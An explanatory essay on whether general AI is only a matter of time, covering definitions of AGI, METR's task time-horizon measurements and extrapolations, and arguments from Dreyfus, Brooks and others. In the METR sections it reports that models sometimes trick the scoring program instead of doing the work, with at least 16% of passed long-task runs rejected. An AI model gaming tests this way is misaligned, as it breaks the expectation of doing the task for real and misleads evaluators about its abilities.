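# Whether general AI is only a matter of time: the gap between today's systems and general intelligence

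## What narrow, general and superintelligent AI mean, and what is in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks people use their intelligence for, such as playing chess, translating a letter or diagnosing a disease. Many of the researchers who founded the field in the 1950s and 1960s hoped to build a machine with the general intelligence of a person. For decades, the field instead produced narrow AI, systems that perform well only on the kind of task their makers built or trained them for. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to classify because they handle a very wide range of tasks. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are openly working toward general intelligence. Some people think its arrival is only a matter of time. Others think that current work won't lead to it, or that it could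 take centuries.

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, gives a practical way to distinguish it from narrow AI. When the task or its setting changes a little, a narrow system usually needs someone to reprogram or reconfigure it, whereas a person adapts unaided and carries over what they learned elsewhere. Goertzel grants that generality has limits, since no real system, human beings included, could be equally good at learning everything. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects definitions that measure generality by the human range of abilities. The meaning of "intelligence" is also in dispute. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six families of definition, including IQ scores, adaptation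 to an environment, efficiency in learning and the power to predict, and finds none that researchers widely accept.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper. According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 as a title for a book that Goertzel was editing. The term has never had one agreed meaning. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Surveys of experts often ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical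 person. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, leave out economic value and require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they divide into ten equally weighted abilities.

Two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they define AGI differently. A system that did most office work well but retained nothing from one week to the next might come close to the charter's standard. It would lose a tenth of the marks on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use, because one of their ten abilities is the lasting storage of new memories. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57% overall and zero on that ability. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to judge whether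 the model qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. In everyday talk, people have begun to confuse it with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence or something else, such as consciousness.

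### Level of skill and breadth of skill

Much of this confusion comes from conflating how well a system performs with the range of tasks it can attempt. Musser uses two examples to show that these are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The first large language models were barely articulate, yet a user could ask them about almost anything.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, turned the idea into a grid of performance (the depth of a system's abilities) and generality (their breadth). They rate performance against adults who have the relevant skill. They class the calculator as ordinary software rather than AI. In September 2023 they placed some well-known systems as follows.

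| Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: level with an unskilled person or slightly better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT and its rivals of 2023 |
| Competent: at or above the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | none |
| Expert: top tenth of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
| Exceptional: top hundredth | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none |
| Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | none; this cell is superintelligence |

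A general system's row depends on its performance on most cognitive tasks, so a model can write short essays at the competent level and still rank as emerging overall. One weakness of the grid is that it has only two columns, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and instead use five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

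Even ChatGPT's place in the right-hand column is disputed. Agüera y Arcas argues that language models became general as soon as they could handle language, because predicting the next word of any text requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. Goertzel, writing about the same generation of models, called them narrow systems whose narrowness users overlook. In his view, they were limited to the range of tasks that people had already illustrated on the internet, which is far wider than any one person's repertoire, and they could not generalise to very different situations.

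A system can also move down a column of the grid without moving across it. Stockfish could double its lead over the world chess champion and be no closer to filling in a tax return. Anyone who holds that every improvement in AI brings general intelligence nearer is therefore assuming that narrow and general intelligence lie on one line (the continuum claim). In 2014 Goertzel came close to denying this with his "core AGI hypothesis", which states that building systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise differs in kind from building narrower ones. By his account, most of the researchers who gathered around the AGI conferences from 2006 onward worked on some version of that hypothesis, while those drawn in later by the success of neural networks tend to expect general intelligence to follow step by step.

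### How present systems work

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. The network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives enormous amounts of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next at each point. An algorithm compares these with the actual continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The network learns rules of grammar and facts such as the capital of France to the extent that they help it predict text, without anyone programming them in. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the algorithm makes highly rated behaviour more likely. In *Measuring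 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants.

Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data or parameters (chiefly the weights just described) without changing the basic method. It accounted for most of the earlier gains, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Scaling is expensive, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers can instead improve algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching a given level of performance with less computation. A gain in efficiency can have much the same effect as a larger budget, but it requires inventing a better method.

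An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, with limited human oversight. Usually, a language model receives the goal and writes a command, such as "open this file" or "run this program". The surrounding software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next command, until the job is finished or abandoned. In a test, this software is called the harness, and it gives the model memory, tools and a way to act. The harness makes it harder to judge how intelligent the model itself is. Burnell and colleagues compare the problem to concluding that a person has become cleverer because they were given a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people will use and its parts are getting harder to separate.

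A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. According to Burnell and colleagues, a good benchmark keeps its questions private, so that no system can have seen the answers in training, and comes with results from a broad sample of adults tested under the same conditions. Many benchmarks meet neither condition. Even a sound score is evidence only about the kinds of tasks in the benchmark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better in tests than their usefulness in practice would suggest, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

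In December 2026 the strongest systems are language models that work as agents. They write and test software, operate office and design programs, find and exploit security flaws, and contribute new results to mathematics. Fried lists some of the uses that OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra in September, including laying out a printed circuit board and drafting a tax return from a wage statement. Developers also use such systems to build their successors, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* Anthropic describes this practice as increasing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The systems' abilities are uneven, or "jagged" in the field's term. At the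 start of the year the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described leading systems as excelling on difficult benchmarks while failing at some basic tasks and struggling with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems.

### What "a matter of time" can mean

Someone who calls general AI a matter of time may be making any of three claims. The possibility claim is that people could build such a machine at all. The method claim is that continuing with present methods will produce it. The timing claim is that it will come within years or a few decades. Speakers often shift between these claims without noticing, although different evidence bears on each. The usual argument for the possibility claim is that the human brain is a physical system and already has general intelligence. That is no evidence about whether a network trained on text will have it too, or about when general AI will arrive.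 It also doesn't show that anyone will ever build the machine, since people leave many possible things unbuilt.

Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to create AGI and plainly thinks it is possible. But in 2023 he argued that incrementally improving language models was not a viable route to human-level AGI, at least with any amount of computation that people could realistically obtain. He allowed that such models might serve as components of a different design. After using GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

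His position leaves the timing claim open, because a better design might be found next year. A person could also consistently hold the reverse view, that present methods are sufficient in principle but need more computation than anyone will be able to supply for a very long time. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that some commentators deny AGI will ever be reached, while others, including Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, have suggested that some current models are already a kind of AGI.

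The word "incremental" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean scaling, which enlarges a fixed method, or it can mean accumulating many small inventions until the method has little in common with the original. Recent progress has involved both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from new training techniques applied after the first stage and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Some of these gains are hard to classify. Letting a model work through more intermediate steps before it answers uses more computation, but researchers first had to find out how to make those steps useful.

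The meaning of "incremental progress" affects what an argument against it can establish. Goertzel's 2023 case covered the kind of language models then in use, along with the tools and interfaces that developers might attach to them. He expressly excluded future descendants with radically new elements, such as a different learning algorithm. If he was right, enlarging those models will not produce general AI, but accumulating new ideas may still do so. Defenders of steady progress face a similar difficulty. Ten years of rising scores do not show that a fixed method produced the rise. If every new idea counts as an increment, then predicting that increments will suffice only means predicting that somebody will eventually think of whatever is missing. That may well be true, but it gives no reason to expect the missing idea soon.

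Four views on the prospects for general AI have serious defenders. The first is that the current steady improvement will reach general intelligence and then pass it. The second is that today's methods cannot get there, however far people push them. The third is that general AI is achievable but may need centuries of work, as chemistry did, because the basic understanding is not yet in place. The second and third views are compatible and support each other. Defenders of the fourth reject the usual question. They argue that intelligence is a collection of abilities, and that machines overtake people in some of them long before others, so there is no single gap to measure.

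## The view that steady improvement will reach general intelligence

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman opened their 1963 book *Computers and Thought*, one of the first anthologies of AI research, by defending the field's ambitions. They took from Paul Armer, one of the contributors, the idea that intelligence is a continuum, and they placed the programs of the day near the low end. They wrote that the important thing was to keep moving toward the human level, because not "a single piece of evidence, no logical argument, no proof or theorem" had ever shown an insurmountable hurdle on the way. Armer allowed that machines might have some upper limit, but he saw no evidence that it was close to their level at the time.

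Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quoted both passages to attack them, and remarked that a fifteenth-century alchemist could have defended the search for the philosopher's stone in the same words. Feigenbaum and Feldman put the burden of proof in the right place if they were defending further research. Anyone who wants to stop a promising line of work ought to show what stands in its way, and even Dreyfus admitted that people who preferred some concrete results to none "cannot be refuted". But a prediction of success needs more support than the lack of a disproof, since most things that never happen were never proved impossible. They also took the continuum claim for granted, considering only obstacles between their programs and human intelligence and not the possibility that improving those programs would lead somewhere else.

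Armer's position has held up better. He wanted people to test whether a limit was close by continuing the work and seeing where progress stopped. To measure that progress, he asked for clearly defined tasks that only humans could do at the time but that machines might manage one day. Machines can now do many of these tasks. Defenders of steady progress can cite this record, whereas Feigenbaum and Feldman could only point to their opponents' silence.

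### Evolution as a precedent

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) that engineers could build intelligence the way evolution had. This route, he wrote, "demands no great theories or insights (helpful though they can be)". Natural intelligence arose "in small steps through a chain of viable organisms", and each ancestor of human beings had a nervous system good enough to survive with. Engineers can also plan ahead, which evolution could not, and they can study existing brains.

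Moravec also tried to measure how fast computers were advancing. He compared the largest nervous systems in the fossil record with the memory of common large computers, counting one bit as one neuron.

| Neurons or bits | Nervous systems | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | Worm-like animals, over 570 million years ago | about 1940 |
| 100,000 | First vertebrates, about 470 million years ago | 1955 |
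| A few million | Amphibians, 370 million years ago | 1965 |
| Several billion | Early primates, under 65 million years ago | 1995 |
| Tens of billions | Apes, about 30 million years ago | 2000 |

By this reckoning, computers grew about as much in a decade as nervous systems did in a hundred million years, or ten million times as fast. Moravec conceded that his conversion between bits and neurons was arbitrary, though a different one would not change the slope. He estimated the processing power of a human brain at about 100 trillion instructions per second, which he called a risky extrapolation from the circuitry of the retina. Personal computers were a million times less powerful, and he expected two or three decades of progress to close the gap.

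The hardware arrived roughly on time, with single AI chips passing 100 trillion simple operations a second in the late 2010s. Moravec also thought that by about 2010 there might be "universal robots" with the minds of lizards, which their owners could program for almost any simple chore, but no such product existed that year or for long afterwards. Nor did AI progress in order from the abilities of simpler animals to those of humans, since it could write a passable essay well before it could clear a table.

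Moravec's evolutionary precedent still shows that at least one path of small, useful steps leads from a worm to a person, so the distance can be covered gradually. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because evolution followed an enormous number of other paths that went nowhere near human intelligence. Beetles, for example, have flourished for hundreds of millions of years without developing it. Any creature able to wonder about its origins will also find an unbroken chain of ancestors behind it, however unlikely that chain was. And many of evolution's steps altered the design of the nervous system instead of enlarging it. The precedent therefore supports the claim that an accumulation of inventions will reach general intelligence much better than the claim that a bigger version of a fixed method will.

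### The bitter lesson and the breadth of text prediction

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then flattened out, and simpler methods that could use more computation overtook it. Deep search through possible moves succeeded in chess, and search combined with learning from games the program played against itself succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical learning displaced hand-written knowledge of words and sounds, and in computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling price of computation, which favours whatever method can use the most of it. He singled out search and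 learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving without limit.

If Sutton is right, nobody needs a theory of intelligence before building an intelligent machine, which would remove one of the main reasons for expecting the work to take centuries. But his examples all have an agreed measure of success, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence correctly, and general intelligence has none. The methods that succeeded also had to be invented, so the essay is better read as advice about which kinds of invention work than as evidence that invention has become unnecessary. In a 2025 interview, Sutton questioned whether language models belong among his examples, since they depend on huge amounts of human knowledge, in the form of text, as well as computation. He suggested that systems that learn from their own experience might overtake them.

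Most defenders of steady progress nevertheless treat language models as their best evidence. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, only to predict the next piece of a text, which is a very narrow task. Yet the model could translate sentences, do short sums and answer trivia questions after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Like Agüera y Arcas, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever attributes this to the knowledge that prediction requires. He gives the example of a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. A system that reliably predicts that name, he argues, must somehow have kept track of the plot.

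GPT-3's breadth is the most direct evidence that progress on a narrow task can lead toward general intelligence, but it doesn't follow that every narrow improvement does. GPT-3 had a narrow training objective, but it learned from text about nearly everything people do. A program trained for as long on chess games would have become very good at chess but little else. This is consistent with Goertzel's complaint that these models' range is limited to what people have put on the internet. The two sides disagree about what happens beyond that range.

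### How METR measures the length of tasks

None of these arguments gives a rate of progress. For that, defenders usually cite METR's graph of the "time horizon" of successive models. The graph measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. METR has assembled more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates.

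METR then connects a model to a harness and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. In the last step METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction comes to one half. The horizon is simply the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

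Measured success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated the best public models of February and March 2026 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 12 hours, and an 80% chance on tasks of about an hour and a half. A curve through those two points has a b of two thirds. On that curve, the same models have a 31% chance of completing a task that would take a person a 40-hour week. A user who wants 80% success rather than 50% needs tasks one-eighth as long.

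A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not to how long a model can work unattended, as people often assume. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. A model's chance of success at its horizon also varies from task to task, rather than being even on each one. When METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of roughly that length, the model always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times know nothing of the project beforehand, so it compares its two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

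### The trend and an extrapolation

In a January note for METR (2026), one of the main authors of the original time-horizon paper put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months, but reported that horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out, a doubling every three and a half months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, also found a clear acceleration on several measures, beginning around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the current doubling time as four months.

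If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and doubles every four months, it would reach a working month of about 167 hours after 3.8 doublings, or 15 months, in May 2027. It would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after 7.4 doublings, in the summer of 2028. At the slower long-run rate, it would reach a working month in early 2028, about two years earlier than the original paper's extrapolation of 2030.

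These dates depend heavily on the starting estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Starting from the lower figure moves the one-month horizon to October 2027, while starting from the upper one puts it in July 2026, which has already passed. Still, some recent forecasts have underestimated progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March the result for Opus 4.6 had convinced her that this was much too conservative.

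### Where the measure stops working

An interval that wide is a sign that the test is running out of hard tasks. To measure a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left METR with little basis for an upper bound, as Understanding AI explained. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. METR (2026) had already moved to a larger set of tasks in January, but acknowledged that few of those were beyond the latest models either. In May it added a warning to its graph that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

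A month later, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic. The latest part of the trend line, which matters most for a forecast, therefore depends more on judgement and less on measurement than the earlier part.

The individual values have other problems. Some of METR's tasks are public, and when METR (2026) left these out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, though its staff thought the model's high scores on the public tasks were legitimate. They also calculated that errors in the human times might be inflating the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no effect to 60%. Cheating is a bigger problem on long tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected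 at least 16% of the runs that the scoring program had passed.

The estimated rate of improvement is much more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertain human times and for the attempts in which people failed. Counting those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. This is to be expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the doubling time. An error that affects only long tasks would change it, and most of the longer tasks lack human timings, according to METR's paper. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data could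 not settle.

### Whether the line points at general intelligence

Critics reply that even if the slope is right, a rising line on chosen tasks shows how fast systems are improving at those tasks, not how far away general intelligence is. No one knows what horizon an AGI would have. Some argue that it should be infinite, since a person can in principle work on a project indefinitely. In that case, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. But according to METR's January note, changing this assumption in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

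The results also depend on the choice of tasks. METR has been measuring progress on tasks that a program can score automatically. Developers can also use such tasks for reinforcement learning, which makes them the easiest kind of work to train models to do. Horizons are far shorter for other kinds of work. According to the same note, they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen is about two minutes.

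Defenders have a good answer to that last point, which is that a large gap between two abilities amounts to a delay if both grow at the same rate. METR has also analysed nine benchmarks in fields that include science, robotics and self-driving, and found rates of improvement generally similar to its original figure of one doubling every seven months. At that rate, closing a gap of 40 to 100 times takes between five and seven doublings, or three to four years. On this view, a critic who believes in a barrier should be able to name a task on which AI systems are not improving.

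In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) thinks that ordinary work may come close to being one. He compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, extrapolating METR's graph gave the leading models a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own research work (about twelve minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). Comparing the same models reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

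The larger number in these ratios was converted from scores on an index of many benchmarks, not measured by METR, so some of the gap may be an artefact of the conversion. But some of it is real, because the hour and a half that METR measured for public models in early 2026 is already more than seven times OpenAI's twelve minutes. By the defenders' reasoning, a gap in level is still only a delay. The more damaging part of Naam's case is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October. Four months at one company is too little to establish a different slope, but slower growth is the kind of evidence that would count against the defenders. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of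 an employee, which supports Naam's case on level.

METR has begun to test AI models on work that calls for judgement, where progress is disputed. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than earlier models on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that the models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results don't yet show how fast judgement is improving. Until METR repeats the tests on later models, the results are equally consistent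 with judgement being a few years behind programming and with judgement hardly improving at all.

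## The view that today's methods cannot reach it, as a ladder cannot reach the moon

In the early 1950s, translation looked like one of the easier jobs to give a computer. Programmers could store a dictionary and have the machine replace each word or phrase with its foreign equivalent, and the first mechanical dictionary was running by 1954. According to Dreyfus's 1965 report, five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over the next ten years without getting a system that translated well. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and one of the first people to work on the problem full time, explained in 1960 that researchers had solved many problems in the first year and assumed the few left over would soon follow. But they had solved the simplest ones, and the rest were "very hard indeed".

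Bar-Hillel later made the point about AI in general, in a talk quoted in Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He said that people who get a computer to do something for the first time tend to think only technical work remains, when going from not doing it at all to doing it a little is a much smaller step than going from there to doing it well. Treating early success as proof that the same path leads to the goal became known as the first-step fallacy.

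Bar-Hillel had warned only that general intelligence was further off than researchers supposed. Dreyfus thought this was too generous to them. He replied that nobody is entitled to call something a first step without a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind will follow, and that these steps might lead in the opposite direction. If he is right, general intelligence will not arrive until people try a different approach, however long they continue with the existing one.

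### From the man in the tree to the moon rocket

Dreyfus had already illustrated the wrong approach with two images on the last pages of his 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In one, a man hypnotised by the moon keeps inching up the last branches of a tree, and thinks anyone who shakes the trunk and shouts at him to come down is reactionary. In the other, an alchemist who has distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt expects gold to follow.

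Dreyfus pointed out that scientists later achieved both the alchemist's goal and the climber's. They made gold from lead, and by 1965 they had reached the moon with unmanned probes. The alchemist should have left his retorts and studied what metals are made of, and the climber should have come down and worked on fire and the wheel. Dreyfus therefore accepted that general AI was possible. He even allowed that someone might build an artificial agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being, but he denied that programming a digital computer was the way to do it.

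His brother Stuart, an engineer, later said that the continuum claim was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes this remark and lists the continuum claim first among four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident. It gives three examples of systems that people hailed as steps toward something greater: IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3.

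Five years later, only one of those three examples, GPT-3, has led to much broader systems. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but its design led to little outside chess. Watson won a television quiz in 2011, but IBM never turned it into the medical adviser it had promised and sold much of that business in 2022. Mitchell left open how far the line of work behind GPT-3 could go, writing that researchers still disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would produce real understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing.

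Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, gives the most detailed version of the image in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020. He compares AI research from 1956 onward to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to the first engine light and powerful enough for an aeroplane. Aeroplanes transformed war, trade and travel, and Brooks expects deep learning to matter as much. He also expects people to replace it, since no modern aircraft engine works like those of 1903. But in his analogy human-level intelligence is on the moon, and a hundred years of improving aeroplanes will not get anyone there, because the trip needs rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks says he held this belief first and looked for an analogy afterwards.

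### What the argument has to prove

Without the trees and aeroplanes, the argument goes like this:

1. Today's methods have brought steady gains on the tasks that people have tried.
2. General intelligence needs some further ingredient, which those gains did not require.
3. Today's methods cannot supply that ingredient, however much anyone enlarges them.
4. So enlarging them will not produce general intelligence, and the gains are no evidence that it is getting closer.

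Nobody disputes the gains, and the conclusion follows if the other premises are true. The disagreement is about whether today's systems lack a necessary ingredient, and whether today's methods are unable to supply it at any scale. The ladder analogy is no evidence on either question. People know that a ladder won't reach the moon because they know roughly how far away the moon is and how ladders behave. If they didn't know whether the goal was as near as a roof or as far as the moon, they couldn't find out by looking at the ladder.

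The image contains a useful warning about measurement. A man who climbs a thirty-metre tree gets nearer to the moon, by about one part in 13 million, but height is the wrong measure of his progress because the hard part of the journey is reaching a high enough speed. METR's time horizon could likewise rise without measuring progress on the hard part of building general AI.

Critics of an AI method have occasionally proved that it had a limit. Dreyfus and Dreyfus give an example in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network, in the 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a mathematical study of single-layer perceptrons. They proved, among other things, that such a network needs an impractically large number of parts to tell whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even.

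The simplest case has two points, with weights w1 and w2, and one unit, which fires when the weights of the lit points add up to more than a threshold T. The unit should fire when exactly one point is lit, so w1 and w2 must each be greater than T. It should not fire when neither is lit, so T must be zero or more. But w1 and w2 together are then also greater than T, so the unit wrongly fires when both points are lit. No choice of weights avoids this, so training cannot help.

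The ladder argument works here because the method and the task are both exactly defined. But the limit was easy to get around, since a second unit can detect that both points are lit and cancel the response. The theorems do not apply to networks with such extra layers, and today's large language models have many layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that adding layers would be sterile. According to the Dreyfus brothers, most of the field took the question as settled. Rosenblatt lost his funding.

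Theorists have proved limits on what a language model can compute in a single pass, but many of these disappear once the model can write out intermediate steps. No one can attempt a similar proof about general intelligence as a whole, because no one has stated exactly what it requires. The argument that today's methods lack something essential therefore has to rest on weaker evidence, such as abilities that stay absent as models grow, or skills that fail on unfamiliar tasks.

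### How deep the gravity well is

Brooks says we don't yet know how hard general AI will be to reach. He compares this to not knowing "how deep is our gravity well", meaning how much effort it takes to get off the planet. If the Earth were twice as wide, he suggests, today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit, and if it were four times as wide, chemical rockets might never be enough.

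A rocket has to carry the fuel that it will burn later, so extra speed needs extra fuel, which needs more fuel to lift it. In 1903, the year the Wright brothers first flew, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation for this:

m0 / m1 = e^(Δv / ve)

Here m0 is the mass of the fuelled rocket, m1 is its mass when the fuel is gone, Δv is the total speed it needs to gain, ve is the speed of its exhaust, and e is about 2.718. Reaching low Earth orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3.5 km/s, typical of a good chemical engine, the exponent is 9.4/3.5, or 2.69, and the mass ratio is about 15, so fuel makes up about fourteen fifteenths of the rocket's mass on the launch pad.

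A planet with Earth's density and twice its diameter has twice the surface gravity. Orbital speed depends on the square root of gravity times radius, so it doubles too. The table assumes the losses grow in proportion to speed. Its last column includes the weight of the rocket itself, assuming that each stage adds 4.7 km/s and drops off when empty, with tanks and engines making up a tenth of its weight.

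| Diameter of planet | Speed needed | Mass ratio | Tonnes at launch per tonne in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the Earth's | 4.7 km/s | 4 | 6 |
| The Earth's | 9.4 km/s | 15 | 31 |
| Twice the Earth's | 18.8 km/s | 215 | 970 |
| Four times the Earth's | 37.6 km/s | 46,000 | 950,000 |

The Saturn V, which took astronauts to the moon, weighed about 3,000 tonnes at launch. By this calculation, a rocket of that weight could put roughly 100 tonnes into orbit around the Earth, three tonnes around a planet with twice Earth's diameter, and three kilograms around one with four times Earth's diameter. An engineer who knew everything about rockets but was unsure of the planet's size by a factor of four would be unsure of the rocket size needed for a given payload by a factor of about 30,000.

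This is a good argument against anyone who is confident that human-level AI is two or three decades away, but it is equally good against Brooks's own conclusion that the goal will be out of reach "for a long, long time". If nobody knows the size of the planet, it could be half as wide as the Earth, and a single stage would be enough. His comparison with flight even implies a fairly early date. People landed on the moon 66 years after the first powered flight, and Brooks puts AI's equivalent of that flight at about 2010, so human-level AI would be due around 2076. That date is hard to square with his statement that his forecasts are ten or twenty times longer than those of the next most pessimistic expert.

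The equation also shows how much a better engine helps. Doubling the exhaust speed cuts the mass ratio on the planet of twice the diameter from 215 to 15. Brooks is right that people in this situation should look for a new engine instead of building a bigger version of the old one. But such an advance can also make a hopeless project feasible quite suddenly, so predicting a long wait is as risky as predicting a short one.

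Because Tsiolkovsky knew the size of the Earth, he could calculate what a rocket would need to reach orbit, more than fifty years before anyone built one. He could also have shown exactly why a balloon could not get there. AI researchers have no equation for calculating what general intelligence requires. They are closer to the people of two hundred years ago whom Brooks mentions, who could not have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets would reach the moon.

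### Dreyfus's missing ingredients and Papert's reply

Unlike Brooks, Dreyfus said what was missing. In his 1965 report, he credited people with three abilities that he thought no digital computer could have. They can keep a mass of possibly relevant facts at the edge of awareness without checking them one by one. They can tell the essential parts of a situation from the incidental ones. And they can tolerate ambiguity, settling the meaning of a word only as precisely as they need to.

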